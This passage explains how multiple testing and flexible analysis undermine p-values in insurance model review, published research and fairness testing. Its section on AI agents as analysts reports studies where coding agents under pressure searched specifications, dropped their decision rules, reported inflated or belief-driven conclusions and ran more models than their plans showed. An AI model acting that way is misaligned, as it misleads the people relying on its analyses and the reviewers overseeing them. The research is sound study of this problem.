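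Large insurers also have enough policies for very weak relationships to pass, as the hiring guidelines' authors recognized for tests.

### The best of 1,000 variables

Under item B.3.b, the NAIC gives the example of an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and selects the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. The NAIC calls this a "far, far weaker case" for significance than if the insurer had tested only that variable and found the same p-value.

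The white paper does not work out how much weaker, but the calculation is short. If all 1,000 variables are independent noise, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.001 is:

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

A search through 1,000 tests of pure noise would produce a p-value of 0.001 or lower more often than not. To hold the family-wise error rate at 5%, the insurer would need a cut-off of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which is one-twentieth of the winning p-value.

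| Independent noise variables tested | Chance that the best has p ≤ 0.001 | Cut-off for a 5% family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.00005 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.00001 |

The chance of a spurious result also depends on how similar the variables are. Suppose the 1,000 variables are 20 slightly different versions of each of 50 measurements, such as average rainfall over various periods. If the versions are nearly identical, the search amounts to about 50 independent tests. The best variable then has only about a 5% chance of reaching 0.001 by luck, and one that reaches it roughly meets the threshold corrected for 50 tests. A reviewer who knows only that the insurer tried 1,000 variables can't tell whether the search was closer to 50 independent tests or 1,000, but a list of the rejected variables would help.

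A lone variable makes a stronger case partly because fewer tests were run, but also because an insurer that tests a single variable probably had a reason to expect it to work. Real variables as strong as those assumed for the lender pass at 0.05 four times out of five and reach p = 0.001 about 31% of the time, while noise variables reach 0.001 only 0.1% of the time. If a lone variable had an even chance of being real before the test and then reaches 0.001, the chance that it is noise is about 0.3%. In a pool of 1,000 variables with ten real ones, about 24% of those that reach 0.001 are noise. With only one real variable in the pool, about 76% are.

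### How much reviewers learn about the search

Reviewers typically ask for the list of rejected variables last, if at all. It is one of only eight Level 4 items among the 79. The other seven include sample records and access to the people who built the model. P-values are at Level 1, though they are hard to interpret without knowing how much searching the insurer did.

A reviewer can learn the size of the search at the start, so the ranking is less lopsided than it first appears. Under item B.1.g, which is Level 1, the insurer describes how it selected its variables. The NAIC says the description "may address" how many variables the insurer first considered and how many remained. It also wants the insurer to comment on any software that selected variables automatically and to explain how it dealt with overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to one set of data that it predicts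 new data poorly. An insurer that gives the number of candidate variables supplies what a Bonferroni correction needs. But "may" allows the insurer to omit that number, and without the list of candidates a reviewer has little way to check it.

The count can also miss much of the insurer's search. Modelers test interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, as when a young driver's risk depends on the type of car. Forty variables form 780 pairs, and if none of the pairs had a real interaction, about 39 would still pass a 5% significance threshold. The NAIC suggests that reviewers concentrate on why the insurer included the interactions it did, not why it excluded others. That saves time, but the excluded interactions show how many chances the insurer had to find a false positive. The insurer also need not describe every round of adding and removing variables, and its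 reasons for choosing among modeling techniques are a Level 3 item.

Maine's insurance bureau has a 28-item questionnaire for insurers that file a generalized linear model (GLM). Hintikka, Darby and Stolyarov (2021) included it in a presentation by state regulators to a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar. The items include requests for coefficients, p-values and confidence intervals, and for a list of the variables in the model. No item covers how many variables the insurer tried or which ones it rejected. Maine's reviewers can still ask follow-up questions, but an insurer could answer all 28 items without revealing that it had searched through thousands of variables.

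Another reason the NAIC wants the rejected variables is that an insurer might drop a variable that predicts losses well because of price optimization. Price optimization means adjusting prices according to factors other than expected cost, such as how likely customers are to switch companies. The p-values of the remaining variables can't show that a variable was dropped for this reason.

### Validation data and temporary patterns

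Validation data can expose chance findings even if nobody knows how many variables the insurer tried. In the lender's search discussed earlier, 248 noise variables and 40 real ones passed at 0.05. If the lender tested them again on an untouched sample as large as the first, about 12 of the noise variables and 32 of the real ones would pass. Noise would fall from 86% to 28% of the passing variables. Requiring each coefficient to have the same sign in both samples would remove about half of the remaining noise variables.

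This works only if the insurer has not already used the validation data to choose variables. Item B.1.c asks whether anyone accessed those data before training was complete and, if so, why. Repeated checks against the same holdout data gradually make them a less reliable test, a problem that investors know well. Item B.4.b asks whether the p-values come from the development data, the validation data or some other source. From these answers, a reviewer can tell whether the p-values come from a fresh test or resemble the ones in Freedman's refits of random numbers.

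After choosing a model, insurers often refit it to all their data, and the NAIC quotes a Casualty Actuarial Society monograph that recommends this. The extra records improve the coefficient estimates. But the p-values from this final fit are not an independent check, because they are calculated from both fresh records and those the insurer searched when choosing the model. A careful reviewer would ask for the validation results from before the refit.

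Validation data from the same years can't reveal a temporary pattern like the lender's factory closure. The NAIC gives the example of a winter storm in the third year of a five-year data set that can distort both the test and validation data. It suggests that reviewers ask how the insurer tested for stability over time and perhaps request validation on recent data. It also warns that a model can become obsolete even if built on recent, relevant losses.

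Insurers often build a model on national data and file it in one state. Reviewers can ask whether the data suit that state, for example by checking that the insurer uses hurricane data only where hurricanes occur. Some regulators require validation on their own state's data, which are more relevant but may include too few claims to show clearly whether the model works there.

### A rational explanation for each variable

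The NAIC's other main safeguard, item B.3.d, does not depend on the insurer's data. A reviewer can ask why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted losses. The white paper defines a rational explanation as a plausible account, understandable to an educated layperson, of how the variable is connected to real circumstances or behavior that contribute to losses. For instance, an insurer that used murder or theft statistics to predict wind damage would have to explain the connection. The NAIC expects such explanations to increase regulators' confidence that a correlation is not "spurious, temporary, or limited to the specific datasets" the insurer analyzed.

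Earlier drafts went further, and insurers' allies objected. One draft called for modelers to document a basic causal understanding of their variables. R Street Institute's *Predictive Model White Paper, Exposed 10-15-2019* (2019), a letter from a free-market think tank, argued that causality is very hard to prove and that the demand exceeded the actuarial profession's own standard for classifying risks. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from a trade association of mutual insurers, objected that state law provided no basis for requiring causation or intuitiveness, and called the draft's account of data mining a caricature.

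The final text says that an explanation should go beyond correlation, but concedes that "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". The drafters also stopped requiring a "logical and intuitive" relationship to cost and asked for a "rational" one instead. R Street Institute's *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020* welcomed this change because a statistically significant variable may be counterintuitive, but still objected that the draft went beyond its stated purpose.

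In a July 2020 letter, *CASTF Draft* (2020), the American Academy of Actuaries, a professional association, argued for a weaker reading, in which a relationship to losses in historical data is itself a key rational relationship. Under that reading, the explanation would add nothing to the significance test, because every noise variable that passes the test is related to losses in the data the insurer searched. The adopted wording rules out this reading by requiring more than correlation.

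How well explanations keep out noise depends on how easily people can invent them. If reviewers accept the explanations for 90% of the lender's 40 real variables that passed and 30% of the 248 noise variables, the share of noise among the remaining variables falls only from 86% to 67%. If they accept 5% of the noise variables instead, it falls to about 26%.

Inventing an explanation for a correlation may not be hard. If customers who pay by check have fewer claims, an insurer can say they are cautious, and if they have more, that they are disorganized. The NAIC wants model results to agree with the expected direction of each relationship, but it does not ask insurers to record that expectation before they see the results. Recording it first would make the check much stronger, because a noise variable would have the wrong sign about half the time.

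The requirement could also exclude useful variables. R Street credits models such as credit-based insurance scores with helping insurers price risks they once turned away. In some states in the 1980s, it says, as many as half of car insurance customers had to use residual markets, which cover people whom ordinary insurers reject. By 2018, these markets had less than 0.1% of customers in 34 states. The decline is some evidence that better models helped, though other changes may have contributed. It does not show that every variable in those models actually predicted risk.

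R Street also urged regulators to examine rates instead of models, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition does give insurers their own reason to avoid noise variables. If a company overcharges street parkers, a competitor can offer them a lower price, leaving the company with the customers it undercharges. But a small pricing error may persist for years, and a reviewer who sees only the rates can't tell whether a surcharge came from one planned test or from a search through 5,000 candidates. State confidentiality laws are a narrower way to protect trade secrets, since they often let insurers give regulators a list of rejected variables without making it public.

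The dispute over data mining remained unsettled in 2020. The white paper defines data dredging as running many tests and focusing only on the significant results, and says this conflicts with proper hypothesis testing. But the NAIC left to possible future work any guidance on how dredging increases false positives and on the importance of causation.

### Models without p-values

Some newer pricing models don't produce ordinary p-values. Regularized GLMs, such as the lasso, add a penalty for complexity that pulls coefficients toward zero and, in some versions, removes variables entirely. If the penalty is zero, the result is generally an ordinary GLM. The NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) suggests three substitutes for the usual significance tests:

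- The insurer creates 100 or more bootstrap data sets, each drawn at random from its own records with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. It fits the model to each data set and reports the mean, 5th percentile and 95th percentile for each variable.
- If the insurer used k-fold cross-validation, it reports the range of each coefficient across the k fits.
- It fits an ordinary GLM with the same variables and reports the p-values.

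A narrow range suggests a stable model. The NAIC recommends extra scrutiny if a coefficient is positive in some fits and negative in others.

Bootstrap checks can reveal a coefficient that depends on a few large claims, or two overlapping variables that replace each other from one fit to the next. They are much less effective at catching chance findings, because every bootstrap data set is drawn from the same records. A noise variable that happens to correlate with losses in those records will tend to do so in the resampled data too.

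The best of the 1,000 noise variables, with its p-value of 0.001, would look stable under the bootstrap. In an ordinary GLM, its estimate would be about 3.3 standard errors from zero, and the bootstrap estimates would scatter around it with a spread of about one standard error. Their 5th and 95th percentiles would be about 1.6 and 4.9 standard errors from zero, and only about one refit in 2,000 would change the sign. The range between these percentiles stays on one side of zero whenever the p-value is below about 0.10, so it is a looser test of whether an effect exists than the 5% threshold. A penalty changes the exact numbers, but the refits still reuse the same records.

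The ranges from cross-validation are an even weaker test. With ten folds, any two fits share 89% of their training records, so a coefficient typically varies between fits by only about a third of its standard error. A variable with a p-value of 0.3 would usually keep the same sign in all ten fits. The NAIC recognizes part of this problem, warning that the results may be less meaningful with more than 20 folds because the data sets become too similar.

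The third substitute has the same flaw as Freedman's refits if the lasso has already used the same data to remove the weak variables.

The appendix still warns about searching, but with a revised example in which the insurer tests 1,000 variables and picks the one that most reduces prediction error on test data. The NAIC again calls this far weaker evidence than the same result when only one variable was tested. That is correct, because choosing the winner on the test data makes those data part of the search. The appendix also distinguishes the choice of candidates before modeling from the lasso's own selection. This distinction matters for the bootstrap because if an insurer first cuts 5,000 candidates to 200 and then bootstraps only the lasso, the refits do not repeat the first and larger part of the search.

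The NAIC has written separate appendices for tree-based models and generalized additive models. A generalized additive model replaces some straight-line effects with smooth curves. Software usually provides an approximate p-value for each curve, but these p-values are just as vulnerable to multiple testing. Models that combine many decision trees have no coefficients to test. Software for these models commonly ranks variables by importance, for example by measuring how much accuracy falls when it shuffles a variable's values. Even a noise variable can appear important on the training data, so reviewers need importance scores from data that the insurer did not use to build the model.

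### New York's demand for statistical significance

On July 11, 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers the use of artificial intelligence and external consumer data in pricing and underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone). According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance Concerning the Use* (2024), insurers should demonstrate a "clear, empirical, statistically significant, rational, and not unfairly discriminatory relationship" between their variables and the relevant risk.

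The letter therefore combines a significance test with a demand for an explanation. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) adds that insurers must be able to explain a logical relationship between each variable and an individual customer's risk. Insurers should also test their systems before use, at regular intervals afterward and whenever they make material changes. Repeated testing could catch relationships that fade, which a single p-value at filing can't. Neither law firm's summary mentions a p-value cut-off, a correction for multiple tests or a count of rejected variables.

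The letter also sets out a three-step check for unfair discrimination:

1. The insurer assesses whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If there is no initial evidence of one, it can stop.
2. If there is such evidence, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason for the effect. If it finds none, it must change the model and start again.
3. If it finds a reason, it searches for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet its business needs, and documents the search. If it finds none, it repeats the search at least once a year.

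The third step may reduce discrimination, but it also creates more chances for a false positive. An insurer that compares 20 versions of a model and keeps the fairest one whose variables are significant has run another search, and the final p-values do not account for it. The required documentation could help because it gives a reviewer a record of at least some of the alternatives.

Alvarez and colleagues also report that insurers can't rely solely on a vendor's assurances to show that they comply. This matters for significance testing because a score bought from an outside company may enter the insurer's model as one variable with one p-value, even if the vendor tried thousands of inputs to build it. The NAIC advises regulators to review such a score the same way as the main model. It has also been working on a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems and a framework for overseeing third-party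 data and models.

### Who does the reviewing

Reviewing these filings requires people who can interpret a model. The NAIC acknowledged in 2020 that many state insurance departments have no actuaries on staff or have little money to hire outside ones, and the American Academy of Actuaries asked whether states would have the resources to follow the white paper.

The NAIC now offers states free technical reviews by its own staff. In a June 2025 draft manual, NAIC (2025) proposed limiting these reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors that operate in at least ten states, with occasional exceptions. Each state could request no more than two initial reviews a month. The staff would reserve at least four review slots a month for states that must respond to filings quickly, often within 30 days, and two more slots per model to check the insurer's replies to regulators' questions.

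NAIC staff write reports to support the state's decision, but they do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any variable in it. They also leave it to the state to write objections to the insurer and to test whether variables correlate with characteristics that insurers may not lawfully use.

Reviewers with limited time tend to rely on evidence that is easy to check. A reviewer can scan a column of 40 p-values in a minute but could need weeks to judge a list of 5,000 rejected variables. Reviewers could ask for the number of candidate variables and the p-values from untouched validation data, which would take little extra work and reveal much more about chance findings.

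Insurers often file similar models in several states, so the NAIC plans to save time by having regulators check a shared database before they request a review. Only regulators can see the database and its reports, so outsiders can't use them to count how often reviewers question a high p-value, ask for the rejected variables or find that a significant variable was spurious.

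## Published studies: many defensible analyses of the same data

An insurance reviewer usually has to guess how much an unreported search has weakened a p-value. Scientists have measured this effect in their own work because journals in psychology and the social sciences have long favored p-values below 0.05. They have simulated flexible analysis on random numbers, repeated hundreds of published studies, and had dozens of teams analyze the same data. More recently, they have run similar experiments on AI agents, which a lender could also use to build its decision rule.

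### Four flexible choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated psychology experiments with no real effect. A computer drew random numbers for groups of 20 people, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. The simulated researcher had up to four choices, all common in psychology at the time:

- measure two related outcomes, and test either one or their average
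- test after 20 people per group and, if the result isn't significant, add 10 more per group and test again
- adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs between men and women
- run three conditions instead of two, and compare any pair or test for a trend across all three

| Choices available | False positives at 0.05 | False positives at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 9.5% | 2.2% |
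| Adding 10 people per group | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Three conditions | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Two outcomes and adding people | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Those two and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher who can make all four choices finds a significant effect in pure noise more than half the time. Four independent chances of these sizes would produce at least one false positive only about 36% of the time. The simulated rate is higher because the choices can be combined. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons give 72 possible analyses of one small experiment.

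The same paper reports a real experiment that used this freedom. Students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the other group, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the result must be a false positive.

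The short version of the report mentions 20 students and two songs. According to the full version, there were 34 students and three songs, and the researchers checked the results after about every ten participants and asked ten other questions, including one about Canadian quarterbacks. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues rejected a Bonferroni-style correction because nobody can say which choices contributed to a given finding or how many there were. Without an agreed way of counting them, the correction would become one more flexible choice. They instead proposed that authors disclose every variable and condition, state when they had decided to stop collecting data, and give the results without any exclusions or adjustments.

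They conceded that this would not stop someone determined to deceive. But hiding a failed condition would become a more serious act, because a researcher who can now simply leave it out would have to make a false statement. A lender that had to state in its filing how many variables it tried would likewise have to make a false statement to hide the number.

### When the researcher runs only one test

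The simulated researcher tries several analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) shows how having a choice of analyses can mislead even a researcher who runs only one.

One of their examples is a hypothetical study of how well Democrats and Republicans solve a math problem when it concerns health care or the military. The researcher expects the context to matter differently for each party. She could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm her theory, and she would run only the test that fit the pattern she saw in the data.

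Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher plots the results for equal numbers of men and women, then tests only the sex with the larger difference. Although she has run only one test, it will be significant at the 0.05 level 9.75% of the time, the same rate as if she had tested both sexes and reported the better result.

In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, an economics student named Michael Wiebe asks whether forking paths are just multiple testing. The two affect the error rate in nearly the same way, but the difference matters to a regulator. A rule requiring developers to report every test they ran would expose someone who tested both sexes, but not a researcher who looked at a plot and then tested only one.

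Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, applies the argument to a published study about colors. He writes that, whether or not the researchers were mining the data, they had many choices about which people to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colors to study, and they had not registered their analysis in advance.

### Repeating the studies

If flexible analysis were rare, most significant findings should hold up when someone repeats the study with a fixed plan and new participants. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published replications of 100 psychology studies from 2008. The replications had about 92% power on average, assuming the original effects were as large as reported. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replication effects were about half as large on average.

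A newer program called SCORE covers more of the social sciences. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, 2026, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked each plan in advance, and the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. The replications found a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Success rates were similar across fields (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*), so the problem isn't limited to psychology.

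If every real effect were as large as originally reported, a 55% success rate would mean that about 54% of the claims were real. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, for the same reason that stepwise selection inflated the weak coefficient in the simulation by Lukacs and colleagues. So some of the failed replications probably missed effects that were real but smaller than reported.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026) finds in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle a claim. Methods that combined each original with its replication and corrected for bias in the original rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs. Their estimates were much closer to the replication's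 than to the original's.

These projects measure the combined effect of several factors, including journals' preference for positive findings and real differences between the people studied, so they can't show how many failures came from flexible analysis. But they show that p < 0.05 in a published paper is a poor guide to whether a new study will also reach p < 0.05.

Flexible choices are also hard to reconstruct afterward. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles from the original data. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final analysis data but only 28% from the raw data, mostly because they couldn't retrace how the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded cases and built variables. An insurance reviewer who receives only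 the final modeling data can't see those steps either.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

Many-analysts studies isolate the effect of analysis choices by giving every team the same data and hypothesis. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues published one of the largest, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams had country-level immigration figures and data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care and support in old age.

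The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. About a quarter of the teams' conclusions were that the data supported the hypothesis, about 60% were that the data didn't support it, and the rest were that the data couldn't test it. Breznau and colleagues coded the decisions behind each model, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

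Each team could have reported its p-values in good faith. A reader of only one team's report could not have known that other teams had found the opposite.

Researchers' beliefs may have had some effect on their results. The original study found little association between prior views and results, but a later reanalysis of 42 teams found that supporters of immigration tended to report positive effects and opponents negative ones. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), the gap was 2.8 percentage points of support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The reanalysis can't establish that belief caused the gap, since researchers with different politics may also have had different training.

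### Lowering the threshold to 0.005

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed, in *Redefine statistical significance*, that fields using a 0.05 threshold should require 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argued mainly that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence. By their calculations, it favors a real effect over no effect by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.4 at most, compared with 14 to 26 for a p-value of 0.005.

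If there is one real effect for every ten false hypotheses and studies have 80% power, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would cut the share of significant results that are false from 38% to about 6%. Studies would need samples about 70% larger to keep that power. Benjamin and colleagues also point out that in the 2015 psychology replications, original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 (50% against 24%).

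Without additional data, the lender with 5,000 candidate variables would gain less from lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. About 25 of its 4,950 noise variables would pass at 0.005, along with about 25 of the 50 real ones. Noise variables would fall from 86% to 50% of those that pass, but the lender would lose 15 real variables that had passed at 0.05.

A lower threshold doesn't remove flexible choices either, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher with all four choices still found a false positive 21.5% of the time at a threshold of 0.01. At 0.005, the rate would probably be above 10%, more than 20 times the nominal 0.5%.

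Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied in *Justify your alpha* that no single threshold suits every study. They worried that larger samples would leave less money for replications. They proposed that researchers choose a threshold before collecting data and justify it, considering how serious a false positive or a missed effect would be. The NAIC similarly tells reviewers to find out an insurer's threshold and the reason for it.

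This works best when the person choosing the threshold bears the consequences of both errors. A lender that keeps a noise variable may lose very little, even though it wrongly denies loans to some applicants. And if the lender doesn't have to commit to a threshold before seeing results, it can choose one that its favorite variables meet.

### AI agents as analysts

Coordinating 73 human teams takes many months, but an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs analysis code on its own, can complete an analysis in minutes. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, drawn at random. The percentages below weight every team and run equally.

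| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models planned, on average | 9.8 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Models run, on average | 17.1 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

With neutral instructions, the agents' estimates were broadly similar to the humans'. When the researchers told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while the estimates stayed essentially the same. The change was in how the agent turned estimates into a verdict. An analyst might, for example, require four of six estimates to be negative and significant before calling the hypothesis supported. Under pressure, the agent left out its decision rule. A reviewer could recalculate every p-value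 in such a report, find them all correct, and still be misled by the conclusion.

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone would change what agents reported. In one short paragraph, they told each agent to believe, for instance, that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models to report. On the immigration data, agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap among human researchers. In the z-statistics that determine significance, it was almost nine times as large as the gap among human researchers.

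When the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, the agents' beliefs still produced a gap, though a smaller one. The agents' analyses were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the search went on, and the final selection widened the gap further. For example, agents at first found a weak negative association whatever their assigned belief. One with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence, while one with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. That adjustment is standard, so the second agent's reasoning would look sound to a reviewer.

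Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration belief, but it changed only the choice of methods, not the overall estimates or verdicts. The two studies' results may differ because Miao and colleagues required every agent to search through 100 models and pick one.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, likewise found that encouraging agents to search for a result mattered more than telling them whether the hypothesis was plausible. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets. One came from a 2018 study in which 29 human teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and 20 teams found a significant effect. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But when agents were explicitly encouraged to p-hack, the share of runs supporting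 the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, than when they were told it was implausible.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Even without pressure, the agents differed substantially in the measures they used.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analyzed four published data sets with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when asked to explore the range of uncertainty, they searched systematically through specifications and reported inflated estimates.

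Balani and Panda's own experiment is a counterexample. They gave a language model written summaries of four sets of results and, in some runs, told it to search hard for signs of significance. When the sample was too small to settle the question, all 30 responses to this instruction misdescribed the result, but mostly by claiming too confidently that there was no effect. An instruction to be brutally critical caused errors in 29 of 30 responses about a real effect. So pressure can distort a report in either direction. However, the model could only interpret the numbers it received and could not run new analyses until one passed the significance threshold.

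Language models can also add flexibility earlier, when they turn text into data. A lender might have one label customers' emails as worried or calm and use the label as a variable. Each reworded prompt would give the lender another candidate variable, but its filing would list only one. Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models, and found that the choice of model and prompt could change the statistical conclusion. Researchers could often manipulate the conclusion deliberately, even using only the best-performing models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers fix their analysis in advance and run it on the next model to be released, which they can't have tried beforehand.

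Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, so the exact rates may differ for current ones.

### Why tries are harder to count

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, running 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, 5,000 would cost about $84. In an afternoon, one person can now run a search that once needed a team of analysts, whose time sheets and emails might later have revealed it.

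The person who ordered the analysis may not know how many models were run either. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its written plans implied. A lender that took the number from the plan would unintentionally understate how many models were tried.

AI agents can record everything they do, which should make their searches easier to audit than human ones. Bertran and colleagues had a second AI system read the full transcript of each run. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions encouraged p-hacking, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, about what a journal reader would see. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses. Human experts examined 40, and a majority approved 31 of them, although the experts often disagreed with one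 another.

But a complete log of one session doesn't show what happened in other sessions. Suppose a developer runs 50 sessions of 100 tests each and submits the log of the best one. The reviewer would then correct for 100 tests instead of 5,000. Bertran and colleagues recommend disclosing the exact prompts, but this leaves the same gap unless the developer must disclose the prompts from every session.

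A reviewer could also sidestep the count by running agents on the developer's data. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, which compares a reported result with those from many other acceptable analyses of the same data. If t is the reported statistic and T the statistic from a randomly chosen acceptable analysis, then:

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

A small m-value means few other analyses give a result as extreme. For the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses could show a significant effect in either direction. In this comparison, which cost about $100 in total, 40% of the human teams' significant results fell outside that range, suggesting selective reporting.

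The m-value depends on which agents and instructions the reviewer uses, and analyses that most agents prefer can still share a mistake. It also doesn't detect chance patterns in the data, so a reviewer still needs new data to check for those. If weekend applicants happened to default more often in the lender's sample, nearly every reasonable analysis would find the association, and its m-value would look unremarkable.

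### Searching for a model that looks fair

Developers can search for favorable fairness results in the same way. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, to mean choosing a model because it looks fair on one sample when it may not be fair in use. A developer can do this by accident, by trying many models in good faith and keeping the one that looks fairest.

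They used software designed to reduce disparities to train four types of model on Boston mortgage records and the German Credit data set. They measured the gap between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction. For each type of model, they split the data at random into training and test sets ten times. The table gives the average gap over the ten splits and the gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

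| Model | Boston, average | Boston, chosen split | German, average | German, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model type on average in both data sets, but it looked the fairest on the chosen split. If a lender reported only this split, its figures would be accurate, but readers could not tell from them that there were nine other splits.

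The German data cover only 1,000 people, about 31% of them women, and the reported accuracies suggest test sets of about 200. With around 60 women in a test set and approval rates near 75%, the gap in approval rates between men and women has a standard error of six or seven percentage points. A gap near zero in one split out of ten is therefore unsurprising, and the small differences between the German averages don't reliably rank the models.

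The fairest model can also change from place to place. Black and colleagues trained models on records from Boston's Suffolk County and applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in the county, but the support vector machine had the smallest in the rural area. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% in the county to 30.6% in the rural area.

A significance test protects even less when developers test a model for disparities than it does for predictive variables, because the developer wants to find no difference. In US discrimination cases, courts often expect plaintiffs to show that a disparity is statistically significant. If regulators let a developer pass by showing that its model's disparity is not significant, a small test sample would help it pass. Black and colleagues argue that companies claiming their models are fair should have to show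 that this result is robust, as plaintiffs must when they claim a disparity.

They recommend that developers report fairness across several data splits, with confidence intervals, as many already do for accuracy. They also recommend that developers record the analyses they tried and commit in advance to a testing procedure, and that vendors who sell one model to many customers provide a simple tool for checking it on each customer's data. These measures would also suit the searches for less discriminatory alternatives that New York expects of insurers.

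Regulators could also test models themselves on a hypothetical population that developers don't see in advance, much as they test banks against undisclosed stress scenarios. Developers who can submit models repeatedly can still gradually fit them to the hidden data, so Black and colleagues suggest that regulators update the data regularly or use several sets.

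## Drug applications: hypotheses fixed before the trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also uses a 0.05 threshold, but it expects companies to commit to an analysis before they have results. To sell a new drug, a company must show that the drug works, usually in trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. The company must send the FDA the trial's protocol before it tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States, so the agency has a dated record of the trial even if the trial fails.

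### The plan and the data

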